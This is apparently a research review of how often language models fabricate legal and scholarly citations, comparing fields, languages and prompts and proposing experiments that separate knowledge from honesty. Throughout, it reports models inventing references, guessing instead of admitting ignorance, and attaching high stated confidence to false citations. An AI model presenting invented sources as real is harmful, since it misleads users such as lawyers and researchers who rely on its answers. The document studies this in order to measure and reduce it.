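*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) compares false mentions of statutes and precedents within the same answers. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus wrote 189 answers to essay questions from the exam, and a law graduate checked every statute and precedent they mentioned. Of 2,575 mentions of statutes, 381 were false (14.8%), compared with 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%).

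Thin documentation is a natural explanation. A country has a limited number of major statutes, and lawyers constantly quote the same articles, while there are many precedents, most of them little discussed. But a model that guesses an article number in a long code will also usually name a real article by chance, though perhaps the wrong one, while a guessed date and case number will seldom match a real decision. The result also depends heavily on one model. OpenAI's o3 produced 539 of the 676 false mentions (80%) because it cited far more than the other two models and was wrong more often.

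GPT-4o had the lowest share of false mentions in the exam, at 10% to 12%, and also the lowest marks from the legal experts. It mentioned law 408 times, compared with 1,807 times for o3. An answer that cites little has few chances to cite falsely, but leaving out a precedent doesn't amount to admitting ignorance of it.

The share of false mentions also varied by branch of law, from 14.8% in administrative law to 41.4% in criminal procedure. The models made the fewest mentions in criminal procedure, but their error rate there was still the highest. These figures combine statutes and precedents, so a subject that relies more on precedents would have a higher rate even if the models knew it equally well.

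### Evidence that the field matters little

*Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References* (Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 fabricated references at almost the same rate in the natural sciences and the humanities. In the summer of 2023, the researchers had it write introductions on five topics in each field. It fabricated 15 of 55 references in the natural sciences (27.3%) and 11 of 47 in the humanities (23.4%).

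This is weak evidence against the idea that models invent more references in thinly documented fields, because the researchers deliberately excluded highly specialised and niche topics. The natural science topics were clinical and biomedical, and the humanities topics were from philosophy and psychology, all of which have large literatures. The sample is also small. Even if we treat the references as independent, the data are compatible with a fabrication rate in the natural sciences anywhere from 13 percentage points lower to 21 points higher than in the humanities.

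GPT-3.5 did, however, give a false or missing DOI more often in the humanities (89% of references) than in the natural sciences (62%). The prompt asked for a DOI with every reference, but humanities publishers have been slower to adopt DOIs, and many books have none. The honest response would often have been that the work has no DOI or that the model does not know the DOI.

A more recent challenge comes from *Configuration Over Content*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Campbell, Kallmes and Cichewicz. They asked one commercial model to review how common type 2 diabetes is, first in a whole country, then among South Asian women, and then among South Asian women in a narrow age band. Fabrication stayed flat or fell as the question narrowed. The model's settings mattered much more. In reasoning mode, where it works through intermediate steps before answering, the model fabricated 1 of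 71 references (1%), compared with 21 of 54 (39%) with that mode off.

The settings clearly matter, so testing only one configuration can give a misleading picture of a model. The finding about specificity is harder to interpret. Type 2 diabetes has an enormous literature, and a review of a small subgroup can draw on papers about the disease in general. The model also chose how many references to give. If it gave fewer when it knew fewer, the fabrication rate could stay flat even as the literature thinned, which would be a form of restraint. The 1% rate on diabetes doesn't show how reasoning mode would affect fabrication for body dysmorphic disorder.

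Models also differ in which topics they fail on, which scarcity alone does not predict. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries, with web search off. The models fabricated 85 of 300 references. On treatment-resistant high pressure in the skull, GPT-5.3 fabricated seven of ten references, DeepSeek-V3 one and Grok-4 none. On combined brain monitoring, Grok-4 fabricated nine, GPT-5.3 six and DeepSeek-V3 none. With only ten references per model and topic, some of this is noise, and the researchers call their topic-level results exploratory. Still, the choice of model made at least as much difference as the topic, as it did in the larger studies by Naser and by Xu and colleagues.

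### Fabricated references in published papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections: arXiv (preprints, mainly in the physical and computational sciences), bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles).

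Typing errors and obscure sources always leave some real references without a database match. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the unmatched rate from before language models came into wide use as a baseline and attributed only the later excess to fabrication. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. They estimate that 146,932 fabricated references entered the four collections in 2025.

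By field, the rates were highest in social science and computer science. That is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the tests of models, in which language processing and AI did best. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because the share of fabricated references in published work depends on roughly three things:

published rate ≈ share of references taken from a model × the model's fabrication rate × share of fabrications that nobody catches

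Suppose authors in computing take 10% of their references from a model that fabricates 27% of the time, and structural engineers take 2% from one that fabricates 50% of the time. If a fifth of the fabrications escape notice in both fields, the published rates are 0.54% in computing and 0.20% in engineering. Computing looks worse, even though the model is more reliable there. (The fabrication rates in this example are Naser's and the other figures are made up.)

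Zhao and colleagues have direct evidence that a field's rate of fabricated references depends partly on how much its researchers use language models. Across the subfields of arXiv, the estimated rate rises with the estimated use of models in writing, with a correlation of 0.44. That accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields, so differences in how well the models know each subject may also contribute. However, the researchers estimate use from the wording of abstracts, and an author may have a model polish the prose without asking it for references.

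Fields also differ in who writes the papers and how closely anyone checks them. Senior authors on papers with fabricated references had published between 27% and 73% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on comparable papers, depending on the collection, and small teams had higher rates of fabrication. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of fabricated references found in those they accepted, but an estimated 79% of fabricated references still got through. The high figure for SSRN could therefore reflect heavy use of AI, less experienced authors or lighter screening as easily as any weakness of models in social science. The audit is good evidence of how much fabrication reaches readers, but it can't reliably show which subjects make a model fabricate.

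### Room to admit ignorance

The prompts in these studies varied a good deal in how much room they left a model to abstain.

| Study | What the prompt required | Room to abstain | Abstentions counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linardon and colleagues | At least 20 references per review | Little | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, with "no apologies" | None | No |
| Niimi | Five papers per topic | Only by leaving single details blank | No |
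| Mugaanyi and colleagues | References with DOIs | Little | No |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Exactly ten references, with an instruction not to fabricate | Little | No |
| Campbell and colleagues | A comprehensive review, with no set number of references | Could cite fewer works | No |
| Choi and colleagues | An exam essay based on Japanese law | Could leave out a source | No |
| Dahl and colleagues | One fact about a named case | Could decline to answer | Yes, and they were rare |

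Xu and colleagues' prompt discouraged admissions of ignorance most strongly. It told the models not to return an empty list, so a model that knew of no papers had to disobey to be honest. Seifi and Seyfi gave contradictory instructions, since a model that could recall only six papers could not supply the ten requested without fabricating some. Niimi acknowledges that the required format effectively ruled out "I don't know".

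The study by Dahl and colleagues is the most informative about honesty. They counted abstentions as correct behaviour but found very few. If a model is wrong on 60% of questions about one court and 80% about another, and abstains on 2% in both, it guesses on 97% (60/62) and 98% (80/82) of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Its error rates differ by 20 points, but it almost never admits ignorance about either court. If abstentions were rare at every level of the courts, these older models knew less about obscure cases but were no less honest about them, which fits the explanation from incentives.

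Some newer models do leave an answer blank when the task allows it. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked a model to fill in a record for each of 50 publications, including a list of the papers that cite it. The model left the list empty for 36 of them. For the other 14 it named 53 papers, none of which matched the roughly 640 in the reference data. However, an empty list could mean either "I don't know" or "nobody has cited this".

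There are subtler signs too. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini supplied 3,555 references, while the older GPT-4o-mini supplied 7,824 for the same prompts. GPT-5-mini gave about 1,100 fewer confirmed references but about 3,100 fewer that failed the check, so most of the references it left out would have failed. In the study by Seifi and Seyfi, 54% of fabricated references lacked a DOI or PubMed number, compared with 26% of the others. GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 may have had some information about which references were doubtful, even though they presented them as real. DeepSeek-V3 showed no such pattern, as all eight of its fabrications carried an identifier. GPT-4o fell short of the 20 references that Linardon and colleagues required in only one review, which was on digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder, the topic with the fewest trials.

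Naser also gave the models the same topics without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained any. Naser concludes that asking for references causes the fabrication. This is true in the sense that a response without references can't contain fabricated ones, but it isn't evidence that the models are honest, because they also left out real papers they could have cited.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between inventing a reference, misstating a real one and declining to answer. Alrajeh's test also counts abstentions. But the first study covers only biomedicine and the second only data-protection law, so neither can show whether models decline as readily in one discipline as in another.

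### An experiment that would separate knowledge from honesty

A better test would ask for one specific paper at a time, such as the first randomised trial of a given treatment for a given disorder. The model would then not have to fill a list and could not choose famous papers. Experts would confirm the answers beforehand. All the questions would be in English, and the model would have no web search. The researchers would choose papers with different numbers of citations in both large and small fields, much as *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* sorts its 931 papers into popular, rarely cited and recent. They could then compare a depression paper with 50 citations to a paper on body dysmorphic disorder with the same number. Some questions should ask for a trial that nobody has run.

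Each model would answer every question under two instructions. The first requires a reference, and the second allows "I don't know" and states the penalty for a wrong answer, in the same words for every field. Answers under the first instruction show what the model can recall when it has to give a reference, and answers under the second show whether it abstains on the questions it could not answer.

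Suppose a model, when required to answer, gets 80 of 100 questions right in the large field and 40 of 100 in the small one. The table shows two possible results under the second instruction for the questions it got wrong:

| | Questions it cannot answer | Abstains | Still fabricates | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large field | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Small field, equally honest | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
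| Small field, less honest | 60 | 15 | 45 | 75% |

With either result, the model fabricates more in the small field. Only in the last row is it less willing to admit ignorance there.

A single attempt doesn't reliably show what a model can recall, so the researchers should ask each question several times. Xu and colleagues found that real references recur across repeated requests much more often than fabricated ones. A question would then count as unanswerable for a model only if the model failed every time.

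The experiment would need to be larger than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between guess rates of 50% and 65% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 170 questions in each group that the model can't answer. If the model misses only a fifth of the questions in the large field, they would have to ask it about 850 there. Because fields differ in many ways besides the size of their literature, researchers should compare a dozen or more fields of each kind and use the field, not the individual reference, as the unit of analysis.

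## Do models fabricate more in low-resource languages?

Researchers who have measured this disagree. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no relation between how much text a language has online and how much of a model's writing in it is false. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found far more errors in Icelandic than in English. Both groups relied on automatic detectors and neither counted how often models declined to answer, so their results are limited evidence about honesty. A smaller and older study of biographies provides better evidence on that, finding that GPT-4 often declined to answer in Spanish but almost never did in Bengali.

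### Thirty languages and no trend

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues put 51,133 questions to 11 open models, which anyone can download. The models had up to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, so all of them were small by current standards. Each model saw only the question. A detector then compared the answer with the Wikipedia article behind the question and marked the tokens that looked false. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words in which models read and write.)

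Because the detector makes mistakes, the researchers corrected its count in each language:

estimated rate = (marked tokens × precision) / (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of marked tokens that really are false, so multiplying by it removes the false alarms. Recall is the share of false tokens that the detector marks, so dividing by it adds back the ones it missed. Hebrew had the highest estimated rate, at 16.81% of tokens, and Sindhi had the lowest, at 5.83%, although the Sindhi Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Those rates and the detector's scores imply roughly the following counts for every 10,000 tokens:

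| | Hebrew | Sindhi |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the detector marked | 670 | 493 |
| Precision | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| Marked tokens that are really false | 554 | 404 |
| Recall | 33.0% | 69.4% |
| Estimated false tokens | 1,682 | 583 |
| Estimated rate | 16.8% | 5.8% |

The detector marked only about a third more text in Hebrew than in Sindhi. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the correction for missed errors, because the detector caught so few of the planted errors in Hebrew. If its recall in Hebrew had been the same as in Sindhi, the Hebrew estimate would be about 8%.

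The correction also assumes that the detector is as precise on ordinary answers as on the test answers, but precision falls when errors are rarer. GPT-4 inserted between four and five errors in the average test answer, which was only a few sentences long. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false tokens and wrongly marks 2% of true ones. If 30% of the tokens in the test answers are false, its precision there is 94%. If only 5% are false in ordinary answers, it marks 5.9% of tokens, and the corrected estimate is 7.0% instead of 5%. The overestimate grows with the false-alarm rate, which may differ between languages.

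Five of the languages have human labels. Using those labels instead of the planted errors lowers the German estimates by about 25% and raises the Turkish ones by about 12%. The two sets of estimates correlate at 0.83, but they were likely to correlate anyway because both start from the same detections and differ only by one factor per language.

The detector may also have flagged statements that were not false. About a third of the passages that human annotators marked were "unverifiable" or "subjective", not demonstrably false. The reference text was only the opening summary of an article, so a true statement that the summary omitted could count against a model.

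Across the 30 languages, the estimated rate was unrelated to the size of the language's Wikipedia or its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Noise in the estimates would weaken any real correlation, so this is not strong evidence that there is none. The study also leaves out both ends of the range of resources. It doesn't include English, and the researchers could not include languages such as Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil because even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them badly.

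They did find higher rates in models that officially support more languages, with a correlation of 0.88. EuroLLM supports 35 languages, while Gemma, which had the lowest rates, officially supports only English. This may be because a small model has limited room for facts and has to share it among more languages. Consistent with this, the gap between small and larger models was wider among those that support many languages. However, the correlation is probably based on only five data points, since that is the number that would give the reported p-value of 0.049. Model families also differ in much besides their language coverage.

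### More errors in Icelandic, even with the article supplied

Thoresen and Smart gave each model a question and a Wikipedia article that contained the answer word for word. They trained their detector on correct answers and on versions that GPT-5-mini had falsified, then ran it on the answers of five open models. The table shows the share of answers in which the detector marked at least one token. The number in each model's name is its parameter count in billions.

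| | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

All five models did best in English, followed by German, Danish and Icelandic. The smallest model had the worst results, but even the largest had about six times as many marked answers in Icelandic as in English.

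Thoresen and Smart did not correct for detector errors. They warn that false alarms may inflate the rates, particularly in lower-resource languages, where the detector learned from noisier examples. They report that the detector labels about 90% of tokens correctly in Danish and German, but give no such figure for Icelandic. For false alarms alone to explain the larger models' results in Icelandic, the detector would have to wrongly mark 15% to 20% of tokens. That is possible, but the detector would have to be much less accurate in Icelandic than in English, where it marked only 1% to 2% of those models' tokens.

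### How both results can hold

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. German is the only language both cover, so Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did not test the comparison in which Thoresen and Smart found the largest gap.

They also tested different abilities. Answering from memory requires having learned the fact, while answering from a supplied article requires reading the language and writing it correctly. Errors in the second task are faithfulness errors, and a small model could make many of them in Icelandic simply because it reads Icelandic poorly. *MultiWikiQA* (2025), the source of Thoresen and Smart's questions, reports large differences in reading ability between languages. With the article supplied, one Mistral model scored 76.5% in Afrikaans and 22.1% in Amharic.

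Both sets of questions come from each language's own Wikipedia, so their difficulty can differ between languages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues kept only articles with at least 2,000 characters and enough collaborative editing, which left 1,000 articles in Polish, 519 in Sindhi and 186 in Hindi. If the remaining Sindhi articles are mostly about famous subjects, that would help a model much more when it answers from memory than on a reading test.

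Having local people write the questions does not fully solve this problem. *MultiLoKo* (2025) used locally written questions in 31 languages, and models generally scored lower in languages with less text. But Tagalog had the second-highest average score, and the researchers suspect its questions were less complex. *MEMERAG* (2025) acknowledges the same weakness in its locally written questions.

Translating the same questions into each language makes the results easier to compare, but the wording can be clumsy. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) compares questions built from translated templates with sentences translated whole. Models recalled more facts when given the whole-sentence translations in some languages, including Russian and Czech, but not in Croatian. The benefit did not follow each language's share of the training data, so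 researchers cannot correct for clumsy wording by adjusting for how much text a language has.

The size of the gap between languages also depends on whether answers or tokens are counted. For Qwen3-0.6B, Danish has three times as many marked answers as German but less than twice as many marked tokens (17% against 9%). Obaid ul Islam and colleagues count tokens, which removes the effect of answer length, and they found no higher rate in languages with longer answers.

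Token counts are hard to compare across languages because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, learn mostly from languages with plenty of text and split unfamiliar words into more pieces. If a detector has an independent 2% chance of wrongly marking each true token, a correct answer that takes 4 tokens in English has an 8% chance of at least one false alarm, while the same answer in 8 Icelandic tokens has a 15% chance. The share of marked tokens is less sensitive to splitting, which also adds to the total, but it would still rise if false names split into more pieces than the words around them.

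The gap in Thoresen and Smart's study is probably at least partly real, since it is large and appears in every model. But that study tested reading, and the study of answers from memory is too noisy to rule out a moderate effect of scarce text.

### Do detectors get worse too?

If detectors became much worse in low-resource languages, most of these comparisons would be worthless. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* They asked the models for capitals, countries and official languages in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and also asked exam questions in all of these languages except Urdu. One detector was a small network trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. Two others sampled several answers and checked how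 well the answers agreed.

The models' accuracy fell much more than the performance of the detector trained on internal activity. On questions about capitals, average accuracy dropped from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali, while the detector's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, dropped only from 0.79 to about 0.74. The detector's performance fell more on exam questions. In the humanities, its AUROC was 22% lower in Bengali than in English, and the models' accuracy was 36% lower.

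Datta and colleagues suggest that detection is easier than answering because a detector chooses between two labels, while a model writing an answer chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step. Stable detection also depends on training the detector in the language concerned. Detectors trained only on English answers lost about 30% of their AUROC on questions about capitals in Bengali and 35% in Urdu. Training on all five languages together removed most of that loss.

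This is only partly reassuring for the comparisons between languages. The detectors in the two conflicting studies compare text with an article and have no access to the model's internal activity. A stable AUROC also doesn't guarantee a stable error count. AUROC measures how often a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, so a detector with a fixed cut-off can have the same AUROC in two languages and still raise twice as many false alarms in one of them.

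Models that judge text directly do seem to get worse at finding hallucinations in lower-resource languages. In *Halluverse-M^3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to find hallucinations in question answering and dialogue summaries in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. The models did best in English and worst in Hindi.

Datta and colleagues' figures can't show whether the models were less honest in Bengali either, because the study counted any answer that did not contain the reference answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". Matching by text also marks variant spellings as wrong. This matching agreed with human judgement on more than 95% of English answers and more than 88% of answers in the other languages. An error of that size, even combined with the roughly 10% of translations that were faulty, is too small to explain the fall in accuracy.

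### Biographies in several languages

Another group of studies extends FActScore, a method for grading long answers. A model writes a biography, a second model breaks it into short statements of one fact each, and a checker looks up each statement in a reference such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements the reference supports.

In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024), Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi had six open models write about the same 485 people in 19 languages. Using the same people removes differences in subject, though all of them had Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages and a disproportionate number were American. Scores differed most between high- and low-resource languages. But many non-English Wikipedia articles also scored far below 100% when the researchers graded them against the English ones, so a model could get a low score for repeating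 what Wikipedia says in the language it was asked to use. The models also seldom answered in Javanese or Malay when asked to, and the researchers excluded answers in the wrong language from the scores.

In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) avoided some of these problems by translating every biography into English and checking it against English Wikipedia. The biographies were of national leaders who held office in 2015.

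| Share of statements supported | English | Swahili | Bengali | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62% | 62% | 58% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 62% | 36% | 43% |

These scores don't follow the amount of text available in each language. Chinese has far more text than Swahili, yet all three models scored lower in Chinese. This may be partly because FActScore rewards vagueness. Shafayat and colleagues note that "attended a renowned university" earns as much credit as naming the university. Models also generally wrote less in low-resource languages, and a short biography with only the best-known facts is easier to get right. The shorter biographies might reflect useful caution or just a limited ability to write in the language.

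### Native speakers as graders

In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) replaced the automatic checker with two native speakers per language. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 each wrote 100 biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. These speakers checked the statements about 32 people per language, first against a Wikipedia page and then against the whole internet.

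| Statements supported | By Wikipedia | By the internet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 88.4% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 81.9% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 61.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Pro, Spanish | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Gemini Pro, Arabic | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Gemini Pro, Bengali | 57.8% | 82.0% |

GPT-4's 27-point gap between Spanish and Bengali disappeared once graders could look beyond Wikipedia, because Bengali Wikipedia left out many of the true facts. This is the clearest case of measurement creating an apparent language gap. Arabic scores remained lower for both models, so better references do not remove every difference.

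These scores cover only biographies that the researchers classed as relevant. They sorted the rest into irrelevant texts and abstentions, which makes this one of the few multilingual studies with information about honesty. If we treat an irrelevant biography as a guess, we can compute something close to a guess rate:

| Out of 100 biographies | Relevant | Irrelevant | Abstained | Irrelevant ÷ (irrelevant + abstained) |
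|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 72 | 1 | 27 | 4% |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 63 | 8 | 29 | 22% |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 68 | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Gemini Pro, Spanish | 62 | 27 | 11 | 71% |
| Gemini Pro, Arabic | 61 | 37 | 2 | 95% |
| Gemini Pro, Bengali | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

GPT-4 failed to write a relevant biography about as often in Spanish (28 times) as in Bengali (32 times). When it failed, it nearly always declined in Spanish and nearly always wrote something irrelevant in Bengali. Its relevant biographies were about equally accurate in the two languages. So a comparison based on Wikipedia would show a false gap in accuracy and miss a large gap in abstention.

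English-centred training would produce this pattern if training to decline had carried over to Spanish and Arabic but not to Bengali. The difference could also come from the people asked about, since Vu and colleagues chose different people for each language, although they balanced them by region and fame. GPT-4 may also have misread some names in Bengali script and written about someone else, which would be a failure of comprehension. Still, a difference between 4% and 91% is too large to be chance, and since both models are now old, the test is worth repeating with current ones.

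### Unsolvable problems and invented names

The evidence is mixed. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) reports a test in English, French and Greek of whether models notice that a maths problem has no solution. With an ordinary prompt, most models rarely declined to answer. Two Qwen3 models declined about a quarter of the time, and they did better in Greek than in English, catching more of the unsolvable problems and rejecting fewer of the solvable ones.

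When the prompt warned that some problems might be unsolvable, models trained from the start on many languages caught the unsolvable ones about equally often in English, French and Greek. But they also rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. So in Greek they were no more likely to bluff than in English, but they were worse at telling which problems to decline. This result does not rule out the pattern that Vu and colleagues found in Bengali, because noticing a contradiction in a maths problem is a different skill from recognising that a person is unfamiliar, and far more text exists in Greek than in Hausa or Sindhi.

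Invented names offer a more direct test of honesty. No model can know anything about a thing that does not exist, so differences in knowledge can't affect the result, and any description a model gives is a fabrication. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 invented names, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike", by recombining parts of real ones. They tested 23 models on all or part of the set. Six widely used open models fabricated 33.4% of the time when asked what a name meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

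All of these names were made for English questions, and translating the questions would not be enough to make the same test for Sindhi. Jung and Gonen treat a name as invented if it never appears in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. That works well for English, but in a language with little text online, many real villages, festivals and local politicians would also be missing from such a collection.

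### What nobody has tested

Most low-resource languages have had no test of this kind. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) surveys 51 collections of multilingual tests covering 219 languages. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 low-resource languages typically have tests for one to three, mostly translation and classification, and almost none for safety.

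These multilingual tests of factual answers also leave out frontier models. The newest commercial models they cover are GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind those available at the end of 2026. Jung and Gonen tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, but only in English. No published study appears to compare how often a leading 2026 model abstains in English and in a language such as Hausa, Amharic or Sindhi. The gap may have closed in newer models, or it may have widened because developers taught them to abstain more in English.

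### A test that would settle it

A decisive test would ask about the same facts in every language. Researchers could choose several hundred facts, some famous everywhere and some known mainly where one of the languages is spoken, and have native speakers write each question from scratch in their own language. They would add questions using real names that almost nobody has written about and invented names that sound natural to native speakers. The speakers would also check that no invented name belongs to a real local person or place. Every prompt would offer "I don't know" in the language of the question and state the same penalty for a wrong answer.

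Native speakers would then check the answers against anything they can find on the internet, without knowing which model wrote them, and grade each one as correct, partially correct, wrong, unintelligible or abstained. Unintelligible answers need their own category because a model that can't write Hausa isn't necessarily being dishonest. For the same reason, the graders should note when a model has misread a name and answered correctly about someone else.

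Questions about real facts would measure how much a model knows in each language, and questions about invented names would measure how readily it makes things up when it knows nothing. With 200 invented names per language, researchers could measure the difference between two languages to within about 10 percentage points. They should also check how often the model wrongly declines questions about well-known things, because Jung and Gonen found that models that often abstain on invented names also tend to abstain more on real ones.

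Human grading is affordable on this scale. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues spent $4,581, about $900 per language, on human labels for about 300 long answers in each of five languages. At that price, grading one model in 30 languages would cost about $27,000, and short answers should be quicker to grade. Finding qualified graders may be harder than funding the work, since many annotators who passed that study's screening test left because the work was demanding.

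## Is it the language of the question or the subject?

In the best direct comparison, which covers data-protection law, the subject mattered far more than the language. The three models that Alrajeh tested were nearly perfect at citing the European Union's law and poor at citing Saudi Arabia's, and they did about equally well in Arabic and English. Language matters more for facts that people have written about in only one language, because a model that answers a question correctly in Portuguese often cannot answer it in Japanese. None of this evidence comes from languages with very little text, such as Hausa or Sindhi.

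Many multilingual results don't show whether a model's errors come from the language of the question or its subject. Researchers tested GPT-4o on 2,000 facts from *FactNet* (2026), a large multilingual database of facts linked to the text that supports them. GPT-4o answered wrongly 22.4% of the time for English, 35.7% for a second tier of languages and 44.1% for a third. But the facts sampled for a lower tier may also be less widely documented, so either the language or the subject could explain the rise. The kind of fact made about as much difference as the tier. Within English, GPT-4o was wrong on 34.2% of questions about dates and times and 12.8% of geographic ones. It declined to answer fewer than 3% of all the questions, so it seldom admitted ignorance.

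### Two laws in two languages

Alrajeh separated language from subject by asking about two data protection laws, each in both languages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is among the most discussed statutes on the web. The Saudi Personal Data Protection Law dates from 2021, and the government amended it in 2023. Both cover consent, data breaches, transfers abroad and penalties, so similar questions make sense for each.

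The test has 60 questions about each law, in four types:

| Type | Questions per law | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct retrieval | 24 | Which article of the GDPR covers erasure of data? | Article 17 |
| True premise | 9 | Does Article 29 of the Saudi law cover transfers abroad? | Yes |
| False premise | 9 | Does Article 20 of the GDPR cover notifying the regulator of a breach? | No (it covers moving one's data to another provider) |
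| Trap | 18 | Which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach? | None |

The deadline in the last example exists, but it is in the regulations that implement the Saudi law. Other trap questions ask for the article behind an invented rule, such as a five-year limit on keeping data or fixed compensation of €500. Some ask where the Saudi law grants rights that only the GDPR contains. One asks about Article 32 of the Saudi law, which the 2023 amendment repealed, so any description of its current content is made up.

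Alrajeh ran the test in July 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which are all free to use. The test was closed-book, and a single abstention option covered both "no such article" and "unsure".

| | GDPR | Saudi law |
|---|---|---|
| Direct retrieval: correct | 94–100% | 7–40% |
| Direct retrieval: wrong or invented article | 0–6% | 60–77% |
| Traps: correct abstention | 89.3% | 50.0% |
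| Traps: fabrication | about 11% | 48.4% |

The ranges run from the worst model to the best. The percentages for traps imply about 56 responses on the GDPR and 62 on the Saudi law. Models did worst on traps based on the implementing regulations, fabricating in six of nine responses. They also made up content for the repealed article in two of the four responses about it.

The language of the question had little effect. The models fabricated on 30.0% of traps in English and 31.0% in Arabic. Over all question types, Nemotron (63% against 58%) and Gemini (76% against 65%) were more accurate in English, while GPT-OSS was more accurate in Arabic (64% against 55%). Average accuracy, weighted by the number of responses, was about 62% in English and 61% in Arabic. The gap between the two laws was larger, at 47 to 60 percentage points depending on the model.

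The models also gave 91% of their 90 fabricated citations a stated confidence of 0.8 or more. Their average stated confidence was 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers, so a user in Riyadh could not have filtered out the false citations by asking the model how sure it was.

### Less knowledge or less honesty?

The models plainly knew less about the Saudi law. Whether they were also less honest about it is harder to tell, because they missed so few questions about the GDPR. From Alrajeh's results we can work out what share of each model's failures were fabrications:

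| | Not correct | Fabricated a citation | Fabrications as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, GDPR | 11% | 2% | 18% |
| Nemotron, Saudi law | 71% | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS, GDPR | 9% | 8% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS, Saudi law | 68% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini, GDPR | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini, Saudi law | 54% | 42% | 78% |

Comparisons between the two laws mean little because each GDPR figure rests on ten failures or fewer. Nemotron and Gemini look less honest about the Saudi law than about the GDPR, and GPT-OSS looks more honest about it. The last column also gives only a rough rate of guessing, since the other failures include wrong yes-or-no answers and unreadable output as well as needless abstentions.

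We can't tell from the traps how often the models would admit ignorance about the GDPR, although the traps seem to offer a fairer comparison because the right response is the same for both laws. The difference between 89.3% and 50.0% is too large to be chance, but the prompt offered "no such article or unsure" as a single option. A model that remembers the GDPR well can choose it after going through the articles and concluding that none sets a five-year limit, while a model that barely remembers the Saudi law should choose it because it doesn't know. The score for the GDPR may therefore mostly reflect knowledge.

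On their own, the Saudi figures still show frequent guessing. The models could give the right article for at most 40% of direct questions. Although they had an explicit way to say they were unsure, they gave a wrong or invented article at least 60% of the time. That implies a guess rate of at least 64%, even for the model with the fewest fabrications.

These guesses were partly informed. On answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and being off by one was the most common error. If the models had chosen at random among the law's 43 articles, about 14% of the wrong answers would have been that close. The models seem to have learned roughly where each topic comes in the law and turned that into an exact number. They also overused a few articles. They wrongly cited Article 13, on informing people about the use of their data,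 12 times, and Article 7, on consent, 10 times.

Alrajeh also checked whether the models were filling gaps in their knowledge of Saudi law with GDPR article numbers. The models did this in none of the 15 cases where a trap concerned a right with a well-known GDPR article. Their false citations used numbers that were plausible for the Saudi law, which makes them harder for a non-expert to notice.

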